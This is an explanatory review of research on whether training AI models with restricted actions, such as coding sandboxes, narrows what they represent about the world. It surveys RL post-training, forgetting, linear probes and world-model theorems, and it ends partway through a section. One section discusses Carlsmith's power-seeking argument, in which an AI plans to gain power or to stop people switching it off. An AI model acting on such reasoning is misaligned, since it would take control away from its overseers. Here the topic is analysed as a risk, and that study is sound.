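# How training in restricted action spaces affects what a model represents about the world

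## What the question means and why it is asked

Training in a restricted action space means training an AI system while limiting what it can do. The system may have only a few tools, work inside a sealed test computer, or output only motor commands for a robot arm. Most systems trained this way today start as large neural networks already trained on a broad range of text or images, so they contain much information about matters the restricted training never touches. It is an open question whether the restricted training narrows that information or only the behaviour that relies on it.

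In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, for example, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) further trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly available language model with about a trillion parameters, by trial and error using only programming tasks, 1,700 in total. The model could act only by typing commands into a terminal in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where its actions had no direct effect on anything outside. Hidden tests scored each finished attempt. After training, the model scored 4.7 to 20 percentage points higher on all six coding benchmarks tested.

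Mehta and colleagues compared attempts from before and after the training and concluded that the model had gained "a way of finishing work" rather than domain knowledge, most of which it already had. On one benchmark, the original model's failures were mostly near misses, and the median failed run still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On a task with 20 requirements, it built almost everything but failed 16 of 137 tests solely because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model passed all 137. This is decent evidence about programming, though the team mainly read attempts at tasks that the trained model newly solved, where better habits would show most clearly. All six benchmarks consist of coding and command-line work, so we can't tell from the results whether the model lost knowledge of other subjects, such as medicine or history.

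*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that did test subjects outside coding. In one variant, a four-billion-parameter model trained in a sandbox on software tasks alone. When it answered in plain text, its score went from 22.9 to 21.3 in physics, from 56.4 to 57.8 in chemistry and from 10.2 to 9.4 in biomedicine, while its software score rose from 11.2 to 17.4. When it could use the sandbox, its physics score fell more, from 25.6 to 21.2. Since the plain-text physics score barely changed, a change in how the model used its tools seems a likelier explanation for this drop than lost physics knowledge. But this is one small model, and the tests reward reasoning as well as knowledge.

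### Representation, world model, policy, action space

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. A representation is a pattern in the activations that encodes something about the input or the world. A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for a recognisable concept or function. A world model is internal information that lets a system predict the state of its surroundings and how that state changes, including in response to its own actions. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes, and its action space is the set of actions it can take.

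A taxi driver who takes a job on a single bus route has a much narrower policy than before. The driver's mental map of the city may stay as good as ever, or it may fade after enough years on the route. Nobody could tell from watching the bus which had happened.

### Three kinds of restriction

The simplest way to restrict an action space is to remove actions. Cheng and colleagues gave their models only three tools: a terminal, a file editor and a command for declaring the task done. But a terminal runs arbitrary programs and can install new ones, so the models could still do an enormous range of things. The number of tools can therefore be a misleading measure of how restricted a model is.

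A closed environment limits a model differently. The model may have many actions available, but their effects stay inside the environment, and little or nothing arrives from outside. An environment called a "sandbox" may or may not be closed in this sense. The sandbox Cheng and colleagues built shielded the host computer but had internet access, and some models downloaded software while working on a chemistry problem. Mehta and colleagues, by contrast, list open internet access as one way a later benchmark differed from their training conditions.

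Training can also change the form of the output. A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, and further training makes it produce robot movements instead.

Evidence about one of these restrictions may not apply to another, so finding damage in robot models would not show that coding sandboxes also cause it. A coding model without a web browser still reads and writes text much as before. A closed environment cuts off observations, so the model may learn nothing new about the outside, but that doesn't mean it loses what it had already learned. Training a model to produce motor commands instead of sentences pushes it to change how its internal activity is turned into output, which could plausibly disturb much of the earlier processing.

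### How the training works

Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training. A language model in this stage predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and training adjusts the network's weights slightly after each batch of predictions. Information about chemistry or train timetables helps the model predict text on those subjects, so it learns a lot about both. The base model is the model before the later training under study.

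Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues in the same way on a narrower set of example outputs, which the model learns to imitate token by token. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the model's own attempts instead. In the version that Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, describe, the current policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt and a fixed checker gives each one a reward R. The training signal for answer i, its advantage, is its reward minus the group's average:

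Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1, while the other six fail and receive 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

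RL of this kind therefore acts on what the model already produces at least occasionally. Mehta and colleagues excluded the terminal's replies from the training signal, so their procedure trained the model's choices but never directly trained it to predict what the computer would do next. Any change to its world model would have been a by-product.

RL can still harm a model. Shen and colleagues point out that a policy can drift until it no longer produces a correct answer to some problem even by luck, which leaves no success to reinforce. To isolate the effect, they collected successful attempts from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. For one model on mathematics, pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, was 51.9% with the original order and 59.4% with the shuffled one. This result concerns skills within the training domain,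 not knowledge far from it.

The training method can affect general knowledge more than the restriction does. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by RL only on repairing software. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, went from 86.49 to 86.82, while an SFT version fell to 85.26 even though its training mix included general dialogue. The reward was based on similarity to a human programmer's fix, without running any code, so the restriction was the task and not a sandbox. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a wider gap between the methods after training in simulated environments. On a corrected version of MMLU, one model dropped from 77.26 to 67.16 under SFT but only to 74.88 under RL. A second, stronger model lost less than a point with either method. Whether training in a sandbox erodes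 knowledge therefore depends on the training method, and probably on the model too.

Many RL recipes also include a brake. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs x and is zero when the distributions agree. If a model goes from answering "yes" half the time to 90% of the time, the divergence of the new behaviour from the old is about 0.37 in natural-log units. Wei and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this quantity from the objective to penalise the policy for differing from a reference model. Mehta and colleagues used no such penalty. KL divergence compares only outputs, and only on the prompts where someone measures it, so a small value on coding prompts does not guarantee that the model's outputs on history prompts, or its internal activations, have changed little.

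### What a linear probe can and cannot show

Researchers often examine the activations directly with a linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced. They freeze the model, run many inputs through it, and record the activations h at some layer. Then they train W and b in a simple classifier, g(Wh + b), to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true.

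Probes are deliberately simple because a powerful classifier might learn the property by itself or memorise the examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a check for this, in which researchers also train the probe on randomly shuffled labels. Linear probes tend to do much better on the real labels than the shuffled ones, but more complex probes can do well on both, in which case their accuracy reveals little about the model.

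A probe's high accuracy on unseen examples is good evidence that the information is present in the activations. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is absent, because the probe may not be expressive enough (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Neither result shows whether the model uses the information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe on a model's final layer recovered the right answer 74% of the time on trials where the model had just given the wrong one, against roughly 2% by chance.

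Showing that a model uses the information it represents requires an intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe for a nine-billion-parameter model into features and switched off different sets of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

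### Erased, disconnected or unused

Restricted training can leave a piece of knowledge erased, disconnected, or unused. Erased knowledge can't be recovered from the model's activations or by brief retraining. Disconnected knowledge is still present in the model but no longer guides what the model does. Unused knowledge can still guide action as before, but the training task never requires it.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) produced both the disconnected state and something close to the erased one in a single experiment. They pretrained a small language model on English and French passages, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had largely stopped writing French well before the hundredth update, but its French was only disconnected, because the model recovered it at once when French text was returned to training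 at that point. Erasure began to set in after about a hundred updates, when the model's internal patterns for coherent French began to resemble those for scrambled French and relearning became markedly harder. The experiment used SFT, and Luo and colleagues leave RL to future work.

Brief retraining can mislead as a test, because the model may learn a fact again instead of recovering it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a protocol that guards against this by retraining on text that concerns the topic but leaves out the answers to the test questions. If accuracy still recovers, the earlier training had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. A more targeted test is to undo part of the training. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on new facts until its recall of old ones collapsed. They then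 subtracted a single direction from the change in each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Chemistry looks like unused knowledge in the software-trained model of Cheng and colleagues, because no training task was about chemistry and the plain-text score was as good after training as before. Researchers can test for unused knowledge by prompting the model in a setting that calls for it, without retraining the model or altering its internals. A fair test has to try several phrasings, because a model that fails under one may succeed under another, which can blur the line between unused and disconnected knowledge. Erasure is the hardest of the three to establish. A failed probe and slow relearning make it likely, but a better probe might still find some of the knowledge.

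### Where the question comes from

Outside the study of forgetting, much of the interest in this distinction comes from an argument about power-seeking AI. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives six premises that lead from the feasibility of certain AI systems to the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070. He put the probability that all six hold at about 5%, and raised it in 2022 to more than 10%. These systems have advanced capabilities, plan using models of the world, and have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which means that the models they plan with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. *A Review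 of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs this premise with the related idea of situational awareness, a system's awareness that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use.

Restricting a system's actions does not necessarily keep strategic awareness from arising. Carlsmith's example of a system without it is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which models only the game. He also observes that highly specialised systems may need it less. But a pretrained language model in a coding sandbox has already learned about the world beyond its task, which AlphaGo never did. Carlsmith's account also assumes no particular set of opportunities to act, so even a system that can only answer questions could be a planner.

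Carlsmith's definition does require that the system use its world model in planning, so the three outcomes have different implications for the danger. If restricted training erases what a model represents about people, computers and power, it removes a precondition of the danger. If that knowledge is only unused, the restriction limits what the system can do for as long as it lasts, but does not change the system's strategic awareness. If the knowledge is disconnected, the system would not currently meet Carlsmith's condition, but brief further training, perhaps for a different purpose, could change that.

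## What theory says a restricted agent must learn

In a simple example, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid. A key lies in one of four spots, or the agent is carrying it. The agent can move in four directions, pick up the key when standing on it, and put the key down at any of the four spots. A state is a full description of the situation, here the agent's cell and where the key is, so there are 25 × 5 = 125 states.

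Without the "pick up" action, the agent can never carry the key, so 25 states become unreachable and 100 remain. Within any one run the key stays where it started, so the agent visits at most 25 of these. If the key also opens no door, earns no reward and affects nothing else, then states that differ only in the key's location call for the same behaviour, and the 100 states reduce to 25 that matter.

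*Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version of this collapse. It treats the state as a list of variables. A variable counts if it affects the next reward or the next value of another variable that counts. Under standard assumptions about how causes show up in data, the variables that count are the smallest set that suffices for choosing the best actions. For example, the key's position counts if the agent can pick up the key and earns a reward for delivering it, but not if the agent has no "pick up" action.

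The figure of 25 is a minimum. An agent that also tracks the key will be just as successful, and an agent may well track the key if it is in plain view. Most of the theory on this subject concerns such minimums, so it is easy to misapply to a model that knew more than the minimum before its restricted training began.

### Value equivalence

How wrong can a model of the environment be without spoiling the plans made with it? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for planners that work by scoring states. Let v be a function that gives every state a number, and let π be a policy. One step of planning computes

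T_π v(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average runs over the actions that π picks and the states they lead to. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if this calculation gives the same answer in both models for every policy and function in the sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can't tell the two models apart.

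Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models that agree with the real environment. Proposition 2 of the paper limits how large that set can be. Suppose there are |S| states and |A| actions, the rewards are known, and the sets contain m policies and k functions, none of which is a combination of the others. The transition models that still qualify, meaning tables that list the probability of each next state after each action, form a set whose dimension is at most

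|S| · (|S||A| − mk)

The dimension is roughly the number of probabilities still free to vary. Here m can't exceed |A|, and k can't exceed |S|.

If there are 10 states, six actions and ten independent functions, and the agent's policies use only three of the actions (m = 3), the bound is 10 × (60 − 30) = 300. A direct count gives 270 free probabilities. Each of the three unused actions has ten next-state probabilities in each of the ten states, but only nine of them are free because the ten must sum to one. The bound ignores that constraint. With no requirements, the same count gives 540, so using half the actions determines half of these probabilities and leaves the rest undetermined.

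Adding actions would lower the bound, but adding functions would not, since ten is already the maximum. With all six actions in use, each independent function lowers the bound by 60 instead of 30, so ten functions bring it to zero and leave only the true model. The variety of the policies also matters. Three policies that each mix all six actions also give m = 3, but they generally reveal only averages over the actions, leaving the effect of each action uncertain.

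*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement so that a model need only give each policy the right long-run value. Many models can then qualify, even when the set includes every possible policy. If part of the state never affects value, a model can give that part any behaviour. On the grid without "pick up", a model in which the key jumps around at random is as good for planning as an accurate one, because a policy that is optimal in the false model is also optimal in the real environment.

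That guarantee holds only while the agent is restricted. If the agent regains its "pick up" action and is rewarded for delivering the key, the model with the jumping key will produce bad plans. Grimm and colleagues also show that this looser requirement is approximately enforced by the training of MuZero, a game-playing program whose learned model is discussed in the next section.

There is some evidence that a system with limited capacity can gain by leaving out what its task doesn't use. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues limited how complex a model could be, then compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict every transition. On small tasks, such as finding a way through four connected rooms, the value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the limit was tight. These experiments kept every action available and varied the functions used to define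 value equivalence, so they are better evidence about ignoring information irrelevant to reward than about the effects of missing actions.

### What competence on long goals requires

Value equivalence describes what a planner may leave out of its model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have a model of its environment. Their agent picks each action based on a goal and what has happened so far, and they assume nothing about how it was built or trained.

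A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach state s and take action a, then land in state s′ on the next step", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 90% of the time. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.

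Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Theorem 1 shows that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of this number, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky drawer opens on half of all pulls. The agent must raise one hand, then pull the drawer 25 times. It meets its goal if it raised its left hand and the drawer opens at most k times, or if it raised its right hand and the drawer opens more than k times. The agent can't control how often the drawer opens, so its best option is to bet on the likelier outcome, and the hand it raises shows which outcome it bet on.

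The question can be repeated with k rising from 0 to 25. A competent agent starts by betting on "more than k" and later switches to "at most k". The switch comes near the typical number of openings, 12 or 13, and dividing that number by 25 gives an estimate of about one half for the chance that a pull opens the drawer. Each pull adds two subgoals, one for getting to the drawer and pulling it and one for the result. The first move adds one more, so 25 pulls make a goal of depth 51.

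For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most √(0.5/40), or about 0.11. The bound is loose here. At k = 11, "at most" wins 34.5% of the time and "more than" wins 65.5%, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must choose "more than". At k = 13 the odds are reversed, so it must choose "at most". The two bets are equally likely to win only at k = 12, so the agent must switch at 12 or 13, and the estimate is off by just 0.02.

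The bound is less informative about rare events. If the drawer opened on only 1% of pulls, the bound would be about 0.022, more than twice the probability, and an agent this competent could treat the drawer as permanently stuck. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that imperfect agents, or agents with short horizons, need only a sparse model of the more common transitions.

They also tried the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so strictly the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, yet the recovered models had low average error. The procedure seems to be one that can work even when the theorem's assumptions fail, at least in an environment this small.

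The goals in the proof refer to the action under test. No goal can refer to an action the agent has lost, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to know what that action would have done. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable. Without "pick up", the agent on the grid can never get from a state with the key in one spot to a state with the key in another, so the theorem doesn't apply to the 100 states taken together. It does apply to the 25 cells within a single run, where a competent agent has to know where its moves lead but doesn't need to know anything about keys.

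Shortening the agent's horizon can weaken the requirement far more than removing an action can. Theorem 2 covers agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Such an agent only needs to rank its actions. If pulling a drawer is likelier to open it than pushing, the right choice is the same whether the two chances are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy puts no useful bound on the transition probabilities, even if the policy is optimal and every action is available. Programming in a sandbox usually takes a long series of dependent steps, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

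### Hidden states and random choices

Real agents often act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both cases, provided the failure rate is below one half. Above that level, an agent could flip a coin on every either-or goal and still reach at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing. Random choice also weakens the guarantee, raising the error bound for the sticky drawer from 0.11 to about 0.21. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as a bet between the drawer opening several times in a row and staying shut several times in a row.

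The extension to hidden states covers even an agent that can't see anything, because the goals refer to the true state of the environment. After placing its bet, a blind agent can move at random until it has pulled the drawer 25 times. It may win without ever finding out, but to bet well it still has to know how often the drawer opens. The result fails if the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, because when every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing a single transition probability.

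This caveat matters for a sandbox that hides the outside world from the agent and scores only what happens inside. Neither the agent's observations nor its goals then depend on anything beyond the sandbox, so the theorem does not imply that the agent must know anything about the outside.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches similar conclusions from an agent's average performance, without requiring competence on every goal. The argument is based on how much wrong bets lower an agent's success rate. Suppose one side of a bet wins three times in four and the other wins once in four. An agent that wins 67.5% of the time, 10% below the best possible rate of 75%, must be choosing the wrong side 15% of the time. An agent with good average results must therefore rarely bet wrong when the odds are clearly uneven, which requires it to predict which side is likelier. When part of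 the state is hidden, the agent also needs a memory that distinguishes between histories that make different futures likely.

Nayebi states that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test. Two agents with the same three tools can therefore face very different requirements, depending on how varied their tasks are.

### Affordances and partial models

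A partial model covers only part of an agent's environment. It may predict the results of only some actions in some states, or only some aspects of what happens next. If the agent on the grid loses "pick up", its model can be partial in both ways, leaving out the effects of picking up and the key itself.

Affordances are one way to decide what goes into a partial model. The psychologist James Gibson used the word for the actions that an environment makes possible for a particular creature, as water makes swimming possible for a fish. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) gives each action an intent, which is the outcome it should produce. The affordances are the state-action pairs whose real outcome is within a chosen distance ε of the intent. If moving is supposed to change the agent's cell, 80 of the 100 combinations of cell and direction on the grid qualify, and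 the other 20 run into a wall. "Pick up" succeeds in only four of the 125 states, so removing it takes four entries out of this partial model.

Khetarpal and colleagues then limit how much an agent can lose by planning with such a model and treating everything else as impossible. With probability at least 1 − η, the loss in value is no more than

2R / (1 − γ)² × ( 2γε + √( log(2FΠ/η) / 2N ) )

where R is the largest possible reward, F is the number of affordances, Π is the number of policies they leave open, and N is the amount of data. The first term inside the brackets is the price of imprecise intents. The second is the price of estimating the model from limited data, and it grows with the number of affordances. With little data, a smaller model can therefore be the better choice, and more data makes room for a larger one. This is a good reason for an agent that is learning from scratch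 to ignore most of its environment. It is a weaker reason for a pretrained model, which has already paid most of the cost of learning.

The same idea works for actions that take many steps. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated taxi, which can drop off a passenger only when one is in the car. Leaving out options that couldn't succeed made the taxi learn faster and perform better in the end.

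*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent able to carry out a set of instructions given in language, such as picking up any uncovered block, must have a partial model of what those actions do. In the paper's simulated tabletop robotics experiments, a language model both picked out the feasible actions and predicted their results. Search with this partial model had fewer branches to explore and earned higher rewards than search with a full world model.

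A language model used in this way encodes a great deal of knowledge unrelated to blocks. The "partial" model consists of the predictions the planner requests from it, and the method doesn't remove the rest of that knowledge. So a system can act on a narrow model of the world while containing a much broader one that goes unused.

### Adapting to changed conditions

The theorems so far concern an agent that faces new goals in a fixed environment. An agent must learn more if the environment itself can change. Suppose a system decides whether to treat patients for fever by reading a thermometer, and someone has left the thermometer on a radiator. The reading is now high, but nobody's fever has changed. To keep making good decisions once it is told about the radiator, the system has to represent that fever raises the reading and that a raised reading doesn't cause fever, which it can't get from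 a record of how often the two occur together.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that can respond optimally to every change in a large family, where each change directly alters one or more variables. They prove that, for almost all decision tasks, the agent's policies contain enough information to reconstruct the causes and probabilities of every variable that influences its success. They blend two changes in varying proportions and find the proportion at which the agent's best decision changes. If the agent is slightly less than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causal links.

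The proof applies only to decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, so it excludes an agent that moves objects or edits files. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, that addresses tasks where decisions do affect the environment. The proof also covers only variables that influence success, so it doesn't show that an agent must learn about a key that opens nothing, however much the surroundings change.

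Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, because an agent with a complete table of transitions may still not know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent with very few actions might therefore need a detailed causal model if its training conditions vary enough.

### From a minimum to a prediction

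Capable agents must model whatever their tasks test, and restricted training tests less. An agent trained this way from the start may therefore learn less, but it doesn't follow that restricted training removes what a model has already learned. Similarly, if a driving test no longer includes parallel parking, new drivers may never learn it, but experienced drivers don't forget how to park.

The mathematics is consistent with the example of the experienced driver. Grimm and colleagues prove that the true model of an environment is value equivalent to itself for every set of policies and functions. In the example with ten states, the 270 free probabilities can take any permitted values, including the correct ones, so an agent that starts with the correct values loses nothing by keeping them. Whether it keeps them depends on how training changes the network, and neither the value equivalence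 results nor the theorems of Richens and colleagues assume a particular training method.

Knowledge disappears only if something forces it out. One possible cause is limited capacity, as in the experiments on value equivalence. Another is a direct penalty. To get minimal representations in practice, Huang and colleagues added terms to the training objective that penalise extra variables and extra information about the observations. The RL recipes in the previous section contain no such terms, and the KL penalty in some of them discourages change instead. A third possible cause is interference, in which updates that help with the task damage weights that also store something else. This seems the most plausible danger for a large pretrained model, but none of these theorems covers it, so only experiments can show how serious it is.

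The theorems also can't distinguish erased knowledge from disconnected or unused knowledge. Richens and colleagues infer an agent's world model from its choices, and they caution that this may underestimate what the agent knows, for example if it has an accurate model but plans badly with it. An agent that never gets the chance to pick up a key can't show by its choices whether it knows what would happen if it did. To find out, researchers would have to examine its activations or let it pick up the key.

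These results also apply only loosely to a language model in a coding sandbox, because the theorems on long goals assume that the agent can always return to any earlier state, and a deleted file may be unrecoverable. Still, the theory suggests that a model that succeeds at long and varied programming tasks must know a lot about how files and programs behave. It does not imply that the model must know about medicine, or have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, if success at the tasks never depends on them. It also gives no reason to expect a model that already has such knowledge to lose it.

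If an agent starts with no knowledge and has never had a "pick up" action or seen anyone else use one, nothing in its training shows what picking up the key would do. It might guess correctly from similar actions, but it has no earlier knowledge to forget, and what it knows may well be close to the minimum that theory says it must learn.

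## Agents trained from scratch in closed environments

When an agent starts with random weights, everything it learns about the world comes from the environment where it trains, so it provides a baseline for judging pretrained models. Most research on what such agents represent dates from before 2025 and uses small networks in games or simulated buildings.

### A model that fits the agent's own habits

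MuZero learns a model of its environment and plans with it, and has reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. The model takes an encoded state and a possible action, then computes the next encoded state and the reward. Training improves its predictions of rewards, values and good moves, but does not require it to reconstruct the next image. The goal is therefore value equivalence, which means that the model should predict the same rewards and values as the real environment without having to describe it fully.

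He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well the model predicts the results of behaviour that the agent rarely shows. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they measured

error = | Σ γᵏ · rₖ − Σ γᵏ · r̂ₖ |

where rₖ is the real reward k steps ahead, r̂ₖ is the reward the model predicts, and γ discounts later rewards as before. From each sampled state, they did this for every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the other two.

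Each agent's model predicted rewards less accurately for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern held in all three environments and seemed to grow clearer with training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied. Models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in the pole and landing tasks. Even for an agent's current behaviour, predictions were highly accurate only over short horizons.

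These errors limited planning. MuZero's search is normally weighted towards moves to which its policy network assigns a high probability. When He and colleagues removed that guidance and relied on the learned model alone, the search worked to some degree in the pole task, though much less well than the same search with the environment's true rules. It failed completely in the other two tasks.

These agents could still take every action, but they settled into habits that narrowed their experience, and their models became unreliable about the alternatives. An agent that could not take an action at all would have even less data about it. But the test measured only predicted rewards, so the networks may have encoded more about the environment than those predictions show.

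### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Reward can also lead an agent to represent much more than the reward measures. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. An agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop. It sensed only its own position and heading, and earned reward for approaching and reaching the goal. It had no camera, no collision sensor and no component designed to store a map.

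The agents reached the goal in 95% of attempts in houses they had never visited. They scored 62.9 for path efficiency, where 100 would mean always taking the shortest path. Success fell to almost zero when the agents had no memory and could use only the latest observation.

A linear probe on the memory detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the open area it shared with the true floor plan by the total area marked open in either. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% using the memory of an untrained agent that had followed the same path. The network could also predict walls the agent had never touched, but only by also learning how houses are usually laid out.

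To test whether the memory was useful for navigation, the team copied it into a second blind agent and trained that agent to make the same trip. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85.0 for efficiency, only about 13 points higher than agents trained the same way with an empty memory. The memory was equally useful for the return trip, which is hard to explain if it stored only a list of moves. The transplant shows that the memory contains usable spatial information, but not exactly how the first agent used it.

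Decoders recovered the agent's past positions from its memory less accurately when those positions were on detours that looped back on themselves, so the agent had kept less of the information that didn't help it reach the goal.

Two comparisons suggest that the number of actions was not the most important factor. The first was with agents that had a depth camera. The team found no convincing evidence of maps in their memory, and suspects that sight allowed easier solutions. Failing to decode a map is only weak evidence that none exists, but it is a reason not to assume that richer senses always produce a richer map. The second was with a blind agent that had the same four actions but was trained in a single house with fixed coordinates. It memorised the best routes, and succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

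### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent trained on 250 million moves in this game. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting future states. Work from 2019 had found that agents of this type play as if they plan. For instance, they solve more levels when given extra time to compute.

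Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never", and for most squares it was, so the team used a score that gives every possible answer equal weight. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the raw board. The activation probes also improved when the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, so it may have used the time to refine a plan.

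The team then edited the agent's plan in one set of levels where it could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short path, along with a direction pointing towards the start of the long path. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 28% to 34% for random directions. Similar edits to the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

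This is strong evidence that the agent used the information the probes had found. The agent did not have to predict where a box would be many moves later to earn its reward, but doing so was a good way to earn it. The team also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but left open whether agents learn to plan in general.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, looked for a similar by-product in Crafter, a survival game. They changed only one detail of a state and recorded how the agent's estimate of future reward changed. They conclude that this estimate comes to contain a world model after enough training. The evidence is weaker than in Sokoban, because a changed estimate shows that the agent takes the detail into account but not that it can predict what will happen next.

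### Features an agent can control

None of these studies varied the actions available to the agent. A separate line of research, which began in 2017, used actions to shape representations directly. *Independently Controllable Features* (2017) pairs each learned feature fₖ with a policy that should change that feature and no other. The training objective includes the pair's selectivity:

selectivity = average of [ |change in fₖ| / total of |change| over all features ]

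If an action changes one feature by 0.9 and all the others by 0.1 in total, its selectivity is 0.9. The highest possible value is 1.

Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, trained a system on a broader version of this objective, with no game score. In a small maze, it learned to represent the agent's position along two perpendicular axes. Its actions included a duplicate "up" and a diagonal that combined "down" and "left". The system treated both "up" actions as the same and formed no clear separate feature for the diagonal. Removing a redundant action might therefore change the representation much less than removing the only action with a certain effect. However, training was unstable, and the system often learned fewer features than the environment contained.

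An agent also needs to represent things it can't control. An agent in a maze can't move the walls, but it needs to know where they are to predict its own movements. In *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022) therefore trained one part of a representation to make predictions that depend on the agent's action and another part to make predictions without it. In mazes, the first part came to represent the agent's position and the second the layout of the walls.

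In all this work, the training objective ties features to actions. The results show that a representation can be organised around actions, but not that an agent trained on ordinary rewards would stop representing something just because it couldn't control it.

### Changing the view or the actions

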